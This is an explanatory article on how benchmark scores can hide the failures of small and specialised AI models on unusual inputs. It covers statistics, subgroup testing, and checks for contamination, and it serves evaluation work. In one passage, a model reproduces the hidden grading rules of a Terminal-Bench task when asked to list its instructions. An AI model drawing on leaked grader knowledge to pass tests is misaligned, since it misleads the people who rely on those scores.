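# Testing small and specialised AI models on unusual inputs: what benchmark scores miss and how to find it

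## What is claimed about small and specialised models

A language model is a program that predicts how text continues, one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. Its predictions depend on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A small model has few parameters for its time, which in 2025 and 2026 has meant roughly under 10 billion (10B). Developers train a specialised model for a single field or task. It can be any size, and it may work on images or weather records instead of text. Developers of both kinds often report test scores that match those of much larger general models. Critics say these scores are misleading because the models fail sharply when an input differs from their training data.

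The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, for instance, covers language, mathematics and general knowledge, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, by the software engineer Sean Goedecke, uses MMLU to show how much small models have improved. GPT-3, with about 175B parameters, scored about 44%, while a later Gemma model with 3B scores about 65%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found in 2025 that models that can run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that developers of small open models are more likely to have optimised them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

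### How developers make them

The simple way to make a small model is to build it with fewer parameters and train it on ordinary text. Developers often add distillation, in which a larger model (the teacher) supplies the material that the smaller one (the student) learns from. Goedecke explains that this helps because the teacher gives a probability for every possible next token. In ordinary training, if the text reads "one plus one is five", the model is penalised as much for predicting "5" as for predicting "sausage". A teacher would presumably rate "5" as fairly likely, so the student learns much more from the same sentence.

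Specialised models are usually made by fine-tuning, which continues an existing model's training on a narrower set of examples, such as a company's past support conversations. Others, including many AI weather models, are trained from scratch on one field's data. When an input is unusual, a fine-tuned language model still has some of what it learned from the broad text of its first training, whereas a model trained only on weather records has nothing else to draw on.

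Fin Apex 1.0, a customer-service model that the software company Intercom launched in 2026, is a typical case. According to company figures reported by VentureBeat, it resolves 73.1% of customers' issues without human help, compared with 71.1% for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The company called it "objectively the highest performing, fastest, and cheapest model for customer service" in Fin's *The age of vertical models is here*. Apex is both small and specialised, so if it failed badly on an unusual request, the failure alone would not show whether the cause was its size, its specialisation or training aimed at the test.

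### The claim in three parts

The criticism of these models contains three statements, which need different evidence:

1. Small and specialised models lose more accuracy than large general models on unusual inputs.
2. They show few emergent capabilities, meaning abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones of the same kind.
3. Scores on standard benchmarks do not show either fact.

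The first statement is about how much accuracy models lose on unusual inputs, which is easy to confuse with how accurate they are. Suppose a small model falls from 90% on ordinary inputs to 75% on unusual ones, and a large model falls from 95% to 80%. The small model is less accurate on both kinds of input, but it is no more brittle, because both models lost 15 points. (A brittle model loses much of its performance after a change that a competent solver would handle.) Equal or smaller losses in the small models, found on the same unusual inputs across many pairs of small and large models, would count against the first statement.

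It would be evidence against the second statement if a small model performed one of the supposedly emergent tasks well above chance, on questions it could not have memorised. Researchers also dispute whether the jumps are real. Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that scoring that gives no credit for near misses can produce them. In any case, lacking an ability is different from brittleness, where a model can do a task but fails when the inputs are unusual.

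Evidence against the third claim would be that small, specialised and large models all lose about as much accuracy on unusual inputs as their benchmark scores predict. An evaluator could then infer the weakness from the benchmark. Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores are not such a close guide. *How far behind are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks carry useful information but understate, by almost a factor of two, the gap between open models, whose parameters anyone can download, and closed models, whose parameters are kept private. However, that comparison is between open and closed models, and many open models are very large.

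### The case for small models in agents

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, makes the best-known argument for small models. It concerns agents, software in which a language model carries out a task by calling on tools and other programs. Most agents send every request to one large general model, but the surrounding software restricts each request heavily, with long instructions, a short list of tools and a fixed format for the answer. The agent therefore uses a small part of the model's abilities repeatedly, and the paper argues that a small model fine-tuned for that part should be enough.

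The paper supports this argument with several others. Serving a 7B model takes 10 to 30 times less time, energy and computation than serving a model of 70B to 175B. An answer in the wrong format breaks the program that receives it, so the paper favours a model trained on a single format over a general model that can use five. Agents can also combine models, using small ones by default and a large one for open conversation or general reasoning. Finally, every call an agent makes is a possible training example. The paper proposes logging the calls, removing personal data, grouping similar requests, choosing a small model for each group, fine-tuning it on the logged examples, and repeating the process as usage changes. As a rule of thumb, 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for fine-tuning.

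Belcak and colleagues cite benchmark results in which small models match or beat larger ones. Phi-2, a 2.7B model from Microsoft, matches 30B models on commonsense reasoning and code generation, and Salesforce's xLAM-2-8B surpasses GPT-4o at calling tools. They also estimate the share of model calls that small specialised models could take over in three open-source agents: 60% in MetaGPT, which imitates a software company, 40% in Open Operator, which automates workflows, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These estimates are judgements about the types of call each agent makes, and Belcak and colleagues report no run in which they swapped the models and measured the result. Critics distrust benchmark results like the ones they cite. Belcak and colleagues also criticise general benchmarks, but because they think such tests hide how good small models are at agents'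 work.

The authors also list three opposing views. According to the first, a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation at any language task, however narrow. Its defenders cite scaling laws, the regular improvement of models with size, and a proposed "semantic hub" in which large models combine meaning across languages and kinds of data, and for which small ones lack room. Belcak and colleagues reply that:

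- scaling-law studies hold a model's design constant, whereas small models gain from designs of their own
- those studies ignore fine-tuning, which can bring a small model to the reliability the task needs
- a small model can cheaply spend more computation on reasoning before it answers
- agents break problems into sub-tasks so simple that a semantic hub would add little.

The second opposing view is that one large model is cheaper to run, because its provider can keep its machines busy, while a company running many specialists pays for idle capacity and staff. The authors grant that this depends on the case and point to falling set-up costs. They also accept the third view, that large models have a head start which may persist, but they think the advantages of small models could overturn it.

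None of these objections is about unusual inputs, but two of the replies depend on how the model handles them. Fine-tuning on logged calls makes a model reliable on calls like those in the log. A type of request that occurs once in 100,000 calls has more than a one-in-three chance of being missing from a log of 100,000 calls, and about a nine-in-ten chance with a log of 10,000. Retraining on new logs helps only after such requests have begun to arrive. Splitting a problem into simple sub-tasks does not remove the difficulty either, because a simple sub-task can still have unusual content.

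The authors promised to publish all correspondence about the paper. By January 2026, NVIDIA's page for it had one exchange, dated July 2025, and a note about a backlog. In that exchange, Alexei Novikov wrote that some people now see reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as a replacement for carefully arranged agents. He added that small models would suit banks, which often cannot send personal data to an outside provider. Belcak answered that small models can also reason within specialised tasks. Neither of them mentioned brittleness. NVIDIA has a commercial interest in small models, and its summary of the position for developers leads directly into its products for building them, though the company also sells the chips that run large models.

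### A trial in a working system

In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the five kinds of call made by Wactorz, an open-source home-automation system (sorting requests, labelling actions, issuing device commands, planning automations and writing code). They used 280 test cases built on two real installations, a household and an office. The best model that ran locally, Gemma4 26B, scored 90.7% overall, compared with 95.4% for the hosted Claude Sonnet 5 and 89.6% for the smaller hosted Claude Haiku 4.5. The local model differed from both by a statistically significant margin only in writing code.

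That supports Belcak and colleagues' argument, with reservations. Gemma4 26B uses only about 4B of its parameters for each token, so it needs about as much computation as a small model, but it needs memory for all 26B. Two of the five comparisons also used only 28 and 36 cases, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

In 39 of the 116 device-command cases, the request named a device that the building did not have, and the right response was to do nothing. Gemma4 E2B, one of the smallest models, issued a command in 87.2% of those cases. Qwen3.5 4B made the opposite error, doing nothing on 72.7% of the requests it should have carried out. Their accuracies on device commands, 56.0% and 50.9%, do not show this difference. The 0.8B model in the test returned the same empty answer to all 116 requests and still scored 33.6%.

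Larger models did not always do better. Qwen3.5 2B beat Qwen3.5 4B on device commands, and Gemma4 12B reached 95.7%. In a live trial, the configuration that used Sonnet 5 for everything was asked to turn on the lights when the living-room door opened. It switched on every light in the house, whereas the configurations with local models replied that there was no door sensor. The smallest models still had severe failures. These were not visible in the overall score, but splitting the same test results by type of request would have revealed them.

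### What the critics say

Goedecke's *OpenAI's new open-source model is basically Phi-5* criticises the training data of Microsoft's Phi models, which Goedecke says came from other language models and curated textbooks. Goedecke argues that developers who generate their own training text would be foolish not to include some that resembles benchmark problems, and that the resulting models score very well but disappoint in use. Epoch AI's figures include a comparison consistent with this. Phi-4, at about 15B parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 43%. On LMArena, where people choose between two models' answers, Gemma led by 105 rating points, enough to win about 65% of direct votes. This is only a hint, because voters reward style as well as correctness.

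Goedecke suspected that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, but claimed no inside knowledge. That model has 120B parameters, so if the suspicion is right, the fault comes from training towards tests rather than from small size, and a small model trained differently might avoid it.

Other doubts concern size. Goedecke raises the possibility that reasoning depends on a large store of background facts, or on abstract concepts that fit only into a large model. In either case, a small model with a search tool would still reason worse. *AgenticQwen* (2026), which presents a family of small agent models, lists highly open-ended tasks and very long inputs as remaining difficulties. Raffel (2026), in *When will language models be good enough?*, is more hopeful and suspects that "big enough" is quite a lot smaller than the current leading models. These are opinions about where the limit lies,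 and testing them requires specifying what kind of input a model is expected to fail on.

### Five kinds of distribution shift

The distribution of a model's inputs means the kinds of input it receives and how often it receives each. A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs in training or testing and the inputs in use. For an input x and its correct output y, the joint probability p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y|x), so a shift can change which inputs the model receives (p(x)), which output is correct for a given input (p(y|x)), or both. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes et al., 2022), a review of several hundred ways of testing language systems, calls a change in p(x) a covariate shift and a change in p(y|x) a label shift. Its example of a label shift is the phrase "it doesn't run", which is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. *Reliable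 and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) instead calls a change in p(y|x) a "concept shift" and treats "label shift" as a separate category.

Dividing shifts by what has changed in the input is more useful for planning a test. The dog examples in the table come from *Plex* (2022), a study of reliability in large pretrained models.

| Kind of shift | In training | In use |
|---|---|---|
| New wording or format | "Turn off the TV" | "Kill the telly" |
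| New mix of familiar cases | Photographs of dogs of all breeds | Photographs of terriers only |
| New kind of case | Photographs of dogs | Drawings of dogs |
| Longer or combined tasks | Short sentences to translate | Long sentences to translate |
| Values beyond the training range | Weather records up to a certain wind speed | A storm stronger than any in the records |

A new mix of familiar inputs can lower a model's score. A model that is right on 95% of common cases and 50% of rare ones scores 90.5% when rare cases make up a tenth of the inputs, but 72.5% when they make up half. The other four kinds require the model to extend what it learned, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. For example, a model that handles slang well may still mistranslate a long sentence.

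*Contextures* (2025) argues that for models with very broad training only the mix of data matters, because the training data are so large that a test is very unlikely to contain anything absent from them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives reasons to doubt this, listing new laws, new software interfaces and new tools among the shifts that language models face. A law passed last month does not appear in older text, however much of that text a model is trained on. The argument from volume also does not apply to a specialised model trained from scratch on one field's records.

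### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to establish

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if its kind is absent from, or very rare in, the model's training data. Showing this requires access to that data, which developers seldom give. The software engineer Alex Gaynor wrote in March 2025 that effectively no language model comes with enough information about its training data to tell whether a given benchmark leaked into it. Hupkes and colleagues found so many studies that assumed a shift in the data without checking that they created a category for the practice, "assumed shift". BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks meant partly to test generalisation, belongs in this category because the training data of the models it tested are not public.

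A tester who doesn't know what a model was trained on can't tell whether novelty affected the result. A model that passes a supposedly novel test may have been trained on something similar, and one that fails may have seen many similar cases in training but learned them poorly.

One way to know which inputs are new to a model is to train it on fully known data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes a model trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The researchers then put one typo in each of a chosen percentage of the words, so they controlled exactly how much of the input was new. Because the model processes text letter by letter, a typo could not also change how the text was divided into tokens. However, a toy model trained on children's stories may behave quite differently from a commercial one.

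Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, controlled one stage of training instead. They fine-tuned three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on real requests people had sent to OpenAI's models. Each model then answered requests from a later period, a different group of users or a different place, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of a copy fine-tuned on requests from that same setting. They also measured the shift with MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two bodies of text from 0 to 1. Random samples of the requests scored 0.96 against each other. The average score was 0.54 between periods, 0.61 between user groups and 0.05 between places.

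The models lost 73% of these comparisons on average, which does not mean their accuracy fell by 73%. The 14B model lost about as often as the 7B model, so the trial does not support the idea that size protects a model, but it covered only that narrow range and included no large general model. The measured shift was also a poor predictor of how often the models lost. User groups differed from each other less than periods did, yet the models lost about 87% of comparisons across user groups and 44% across periods. This may be partly because the competing models in the time comparison shared many months of data. The experimenters did not control pretraining, so they could establish only that the requests differed from those used in fine-tuning.

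## How many rare failures a high score can hide

A benchmark score is an average, so inputs that are rare in the test have little effect on it. This is true whether or not the training data included such inputs, so an evaluator can work out how many rare failures a score might hide without seeing that data.

### The score as a weighted sum

Suppose a test has N items of several kinds. If nₖ of them are of kind k and the model gets cₖ of those right, its score is the sum of all the cₖ divided by N. Each term cₖ/N equals (nₖ/N) × (cₖ/nₖ), which is kind k's share of the test multiplied by the model's accuracy on that kind. Writing wₖ for the share and aₖ for the accuracy gives the overall score:

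A = Σ wₖaₖ

If one kind of input makes up 2% of a benchmark's items, it can change the score by at most 2 points, even if the model goes from getting every such item right to getting every one wrong.

Suppose an insurer wants a model to send customers' letters to the right department. Its benchmark has 1,000 letters, of which 980 are ordinary and 20 are unusual, such as an executor's letter about two policies.

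| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 980 ordinary letters | 96% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 20 unusual letters | 40% | 85% |
| Benchmark score | 94.9% | 94.8% |
| Score if 10% of live letters are unusual | 90.4% | 94.0% |

The small model's benchmark score is 0.98 × 96% + 0.02 × 40%, or 94.9%. If it got all 20 unusual letters wrong, it would still score 94.1%. When unusual letters make up a tenth of the post, its score falls to 0.90 × 96% + 0.10 × 40%, or 90.4%, which is 3.6 points below the large model's. The two models score the same when about 2.2% of letters are unusual, so a benchmark with 30 unusual letters instead of 20 would have put the large model ahead.

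This recalculation assumes that the model is as accurate on each kind of letter in use as it was on the benchmark. It therefore accounts for a different mix of familiar letters, but not for letters unlike any in the benchmark. It also requires someone to have marked which letters are unusual.

### What 20 letters can show

The insurer has only 20 unusual letters, and another 20 might have given a different result. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. It is a range calculated by a method that would include the true accuracy in 95% of repeated tests. The interval is about 22% to 61% for 8 right out of 20, and about 64% to 95% for the large model's 17 out of 20. Twenty letters are too few to measure either accuracy well, but they suggest that the large model is better at unusual letters.

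Those figures come from the Wilson formula, which is more reliable on small tests than the usual one. The usual formula takes the observed accuracy p and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 17 out of 20, its upper limit is above 100%. For 20 out of 20, its interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the model's true accuracy is known to be exactly 100%. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions and recommend the Wilson formula or a Bayesian one. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals included the true value only 92.5% of the time. Related questions provide less information than separate ones, so the uncertainty would be greater if the 20 letters came from only four claims.

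The insurer would need about 92 unusual letters to measure the small model's accuracy on them to within about 10 percentage points either way. Unusual letters make up 2% of the post, so the insurer would need a random sample of about 4,600 letters to get that many, unless it collects extra unusual ones.

Even a model that never fails in a test may have a true failure rate above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, for samples of more than 30. By this rule, a model with no failures in 300 trials could still have a failure rate of 1%. With only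 20 trials the approximation is poor, and the exact calculation allows a rate of about 14%.

The rarer a failure is, the less a test with no failures should change an evaluator's mind. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for safety tests, where a failure is a harmful answer, but the mathematics applies to any failure. Suppose an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to fail on 1% of inputs or on 0.5%. After 520 trials without a failure, the evaluator should put the chance of the higher rate at about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to about 44%, and cutting its odds tenfold would take about 4,600 trials without a failure.

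Some kinds of input will not be in the test at all. If one letter in 1,000 is of a certain kind, a random sample of 1,000 letters has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. An insurer might receive 50 such kinds, which together make up 5% of its post. A random test of 1,000 letters would on average miss 18 of the 50 kinds completely and include only one example each of another 18.

### Why tests contain few unusual cases

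Random sampling at least includes unusual cases in proportion to how often they occur, but most test builders do not use it. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The builders took their questions entirely from easily obtained datasets in 12.3% of the benchmarks, and partly from such datasets in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of reusing exam questions written to be solved without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on these questions would not predict how well it handles larger numbers. Reusing old material also raises the risk of contamination.

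Benchmark builders also remove unclear questions. SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real reported faults in software projects. For OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, professional developers screened its tasks and OpenAI kept 500, which Epoch AI says removed over two-thirds of the original tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* gives a good reason for this: many task descriptions had several valid readings, while the automatic tests accepted only one. But people also send vague fault reports to systems in use, and a benchmark without such reports doesn't measure whether a model guesses what they mean or asks.

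*DatBench* (2026), which cleans up tests for models that read images, screened only the questions that every model had answered wrongly. A judging model took out those it considered ambiguous, mislabelled or too low in resolution. It removed 335 of the 1,948 questions (17.2%) in ChartQAPro, a test about charts. Because no model had answered these correctly, removing them raises every score. A model that scored 50% on the full set would score about 60% on the rest. If the label was wrong, the higher score is fairer, but if the chart or question was merely unclear, removing the question also removes a real difficulty.

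Another cause is the custom of giving each question a single correct answer. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) defends the aim of reliable labels and points out that contested questions distort a score, since a model can learn to predict the typical annotator's answer. It also cites a finding that about 20% of examples in several textual entailment datasets, which test whether one sentence follows from another, were significantly ambiguous. Dropping such examples makes a test easier. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021), a classifier of offensive language scored 0.860 out of 1 on examples where annotators agreed and 0.574 on the most ambiguous ones.

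If a benchmark's builders keep contested questions but publish only the final labels, nobody can tell later which questions were contested. *Ambiguous Annotations* (2024) reports this problem with ECP, a pedestrian-detection benchmark whose published data contain no record of disagreement. Recording disagreement properly is expensive because it takes many raters. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for a reliable comparison ranged from 9 to 100, depending on the dataset and on how the analysis treated the raters.

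Scoring questions on which annotators agree separately from those on which they disagree can change which model looks best. *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026) did this with models from 3B to 72B, using questions about the content of items. Annotators agreed on whether an item concerned Saxony, and on that question Qwen 2.5 VL 72B scored 0.84 and the 7B version 0.40. They disagreed on whether an item was intolerant, and there the 7B model's answers were closer to theirs than the 72B model's were. This is only one comparison, but it is a reason not to assume that a larger model will do better on difficult cases.

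### Subgroups nobody recorded

The weighted sum is useful only if the tester knows what the kinds are. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, studied models that read X-rays, where a single label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions. They call unrecognised subgroups like these "hidden stratification".

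Their most serious case concerns a model that detects pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, about the same as in the published work it reproduced. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A radiologist who looked through the model's errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. When the researchers labelled the test images for drains, they found that the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and only 0.77 for those without one, which were untreated and can be fatal. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases had drains, so the test mostly measured how well the model found the condition in patients whom doctors had already treated.

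In a hip-fracture test, another model detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. With so few subtle cases, the Wilson interval for the second figure runs from about 77% to 96%. The result shows that a good average can hide a weak subgroup. All of these models were specialised, and the study didn't compare them with a general model, so it cannot show whether specialisation caused the weakness.

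Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups:

- An expert lists the subgroups in advance and labels the test images accordingly. This gives clear results but misses any group the expert did not think of.
- An expert examines the model's errors for a pattern, which is how the chest drains came to light. Very rare groups may produce too few errors to form a pattern.
- A program groups the images by the model's internal representation of them, and a person then examines the groups with the most errors. For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error group had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error group. The method was no help with X-rays of bones and joints.

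An organisation's existing records are an easier starting point. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) reports that splitting results by recorded details such as age and sex is current standard practice, but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that medically important failures do not always correspond to the most readily available details. The insurer probably records the date and product for every letter, but neither would identify the letters about two policies. Even the right subgroup needs enough cases to give a meaningful result, as *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (2022) points out.

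### How noisy small tests are

Specialised tests are often small, and their scores can change considerably even when the model stays the same. AIME, an American mathematics contest, is a common test of reasoning with 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models usually choose each token partly at random. A number called the seed fixes those choices, and the same model may answer a question differently with a different seed.

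Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models of 1.5B and 7B with 20 seeds each. Scores on AIME 2024 varied by up to 15 points between seeds. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) found the same problem in a 70B model, whose score ranged from 30% to 70% across 50 runs on AIME 2025. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model.

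Averaging more runs helps. Three papers measured the standard deviation (a typical distance from the mean) of AIME 2024 scores with different numbers of runs: Hochlehnert and colleagues, *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) and *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026).

| Runs averaged for each score | Standard deviation between repeats | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.8 points (a 1.5B model) | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
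| 8 | 2.0 points | *Stepwise Think-Critique* |
| 32 | 0.7 to 1.2 points | *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* |

The models differ, but the figures are close to the theoretical prediction that the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. Even an average of eight runs can mislead. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B's eight-run average on AIME 2024 was 42.9% with one seed and 47.5% with another.

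More runs cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from having only 30 questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. The 1.5B model in the table averaged 28.7%, which gives a total standard error of √(0.287 × 0.713/30), or 8.3 points, for a single run. Prediction noise, measured across seeds, is 4.8 points, and subtracting its square from the square of the total leaves nearly 7 points of data noise. After a thousand runs, an evaluator would know the model's score on these 30 questions almost exactly, but the estimate of its ability on questions of this kind would still have a standard error of about 7 points.

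Wang recommends giving two models the same questions and comparing their results question by question, which reduces data noise because similar models tend to fail on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a simple comparison of two models scoring about 50% can detect a difference only if it is at least 11 points. Pairing the questions and averaging many runs lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points. For the insurer's 1,000 letters with one run per model, Wang's rule of thumb gives a threshold of about 1.4 points, so the small model's lead of 0.1 points is too small to show that it is better.

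Many published improvements are also smaller than the noise. OpenRS, a set of 1.5B models with extra training in reasoning, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on mathematics tests including AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the tests with ten seeds, they found no statistically significant gain over the model OpenRS started from. Of the methods they tried on that model, only DeepScaleR gave a clear improvement across the tests. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026), a review of one family of training methods for small reasoning models, concludes that a gain of 3 points on AIME from a single run is usually noise.

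Scores also vary with the training run and the test software, which are both easy to overlook. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating a fine-tuning run with the same data and settings but a new seed changed scores about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. A test of one fine-tuned model therefore applies to that model, and another trained the same way might do better or worse. As for test software, The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that Epoch AI found one model's score on GPQA Diamond varied from 74% to 80% depending on how the test was set up.

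Reports seldom give readers the statistics they need to judge how many rare failures a high score could hide. Only 16.0% of the benchmarks Bean and colleagues reviewed came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing results.

### Weighting failures by their cost

One might object that rare cases matter little precisely because they are rare. If all errors cost the same, that is correct, and the ordinary score already gives each kind of input the weight it deserves (provided that the test has the same mix as the live inputs). When costs differ, the quantity to compare is the expected cost per input:

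C = Σ wₖ(1 − aₖ)Lₖ

Here Lₖ is the cost of one failure on kind k. In every 1,000 letters with the benchmark's mix, the small model makes about 39 errors on ordinary letters and 12 on unusual ones, and the large model makes 49 and 3. Suppose any misdirected letter costs £10 of a clerk's time. The small model's errors then cost £512 and the large model's £520, so the insurer may as well take the small one. Now suppose a misdirected unusual letter costs an average of £500 in complaints and late payments, while an ordinary one still costs £10. The small model's errors then cost about £6,400 and the large model's about £2,000. The difference is £4.40 per letter, so the small model is the better choice only if it is cheaper to run by more than that. The large model's errors cost less in total once an unusual failure costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an ordinary one.

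One of the models in the X-ray study did badly on degenerative joint disease, with an AUC of 0.76, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter to patients because the disease is rarely a significant or unexpected finding. They were far more concerned about the untreated collapsed lungs. They also note that serious disease is typically less common than mild disease. Where that is so, errors on serious disease count for less in an average over all cases, even though they do the most harm.

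The costs are uncertain because they are calculated from uncertain accuracies. The small model's accuracy on unusual letters has an interval of 22% to 61%, so its errors would cost about £4,300 to £8,200 per 1,000 letters. The large model's interval is 64% to 95%, which gives a cost of about £1,000 to £4,100. If each unusual failure costs £500, 20 unusual letters are just about enough for the insurer to choose between the models, but far too few to set a budget for complaints.

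## Checking whether the score depends on familiar questions

In its calculations, the insurer assumes that a model which sorts a benchmark letter correctly would also sort a similar letter correctly. That may be false if the benchmark letters were in the model's training data, because the model could have memorised where each one goes. An evaluator can check by testing the model on new letters that are as hard to sort as the old ones. If its accuracy is much lower on the new letters, familiarity with the old ones probably raised the benchmark score.

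### How test questions get into training

The most direct cause is contamination, meaning that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for it in four base models (models that have had only their first, general training). The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96.3% of the programming problems in HumanEval along with their reference solutions, and copied a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%.

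The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every reproduced question wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first of the four to last. DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This adjustment is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions without having seen them. But the researchers counted only exact copies, so a model that reproduced nothing may still have trained on the test questions.

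Hidden marking rules can leak too. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test for agents, is to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the instructions give no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, its answer included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. An automatic judge found that the model mentioned such rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor.

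A developer can also raise a model's score without using any test questions, by training it on many tasks of the same type. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, argues that Chinese developers can keep up on a public test as long as someone can build practice environments that mirror it. Such practice may teach a real but narrow skill. MaxxBench changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the changed tasks may have been harder, which could explain part of the drop.

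Distillation is a third way for benchmark questions to enter a model's training data, and it matters most for small models because developers so often make them this way. Zhang, Choi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* that the questions developers give the teacher may include some from benchmarks. If they do, the student trains on worked solutions to the test, because the teacher writes out its reasoning as well as its answers.

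Filtering the collection helps only partly. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that deleting exact copies can leave behind paraphrases, fragments of solutions and text distilled from other models. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher trained on benchmark data can pass on what it learned through outputs unrelated to the benchmark, including meaningless number sequences. Searching those outputs for test questions would not detect this.

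Zhang and colleagues developed a way to tell from a student model's answers whether a question was in its distillation data. They noticed that the student is more certain of its words when it answers such a question. Their method looks at the first 300 or so tokens of an answer, picks out those with a probability below a set level, and measures how far below it they fall. A small average shortfall suggests that the model has seen the question. In one trial with a 32B model, a cut-off that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen questions caught 47% of the seen ones. The method therefore misses many seen questions, and it needs the model's token probabilities.

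A test with fresh questions needs only the model's answers. It can reveal that a model memorised particular questions, whether from the web or from a teacher model. It is much less sensitive to training on tasks of the same type, because a model trained on thousands of contest problems will probably do well on new ones too. So a model that passes may still fail on a different kind of task.

### How to run the test

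GSM1k, from 2024, is an early example. GSM8K is a public set of school arithmetic problems that many developers report scores on. The makers of GSM1k wrote new problems to match it and compared models' accuracy on the two sets. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write or generate the new questions. If possible, pair each one with an old question that needs the same method but has different details. Keep the new questions off the web.
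2. Confirm that the two sets are equally hard, without relying on the models under test. People who have seen neither set can solve both. Older models can help as well, if their training ended before the old questions were published, since they should score about the same on both sets.
3. Run both sets with the same prompt, tools, reasoning limit, number of attempts and marking rules.
4. Compare the results pair by pair.

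The second step matters because the writer's intention is a poor guide to difficulty. In *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model rewrote 50 olympiad problems to make them harder, but the average accuracy of 16 models rose from 31.8% on the originals to 44.6% on the rewritten versions that passed an expert check.

For the fourth step, let n be the number of pairs, b the number in which the model got only the old question right, and c the number in which it got only the new one right. The fall in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Pairs in which the model got both right or both wrong count towards n but not towards b or c.

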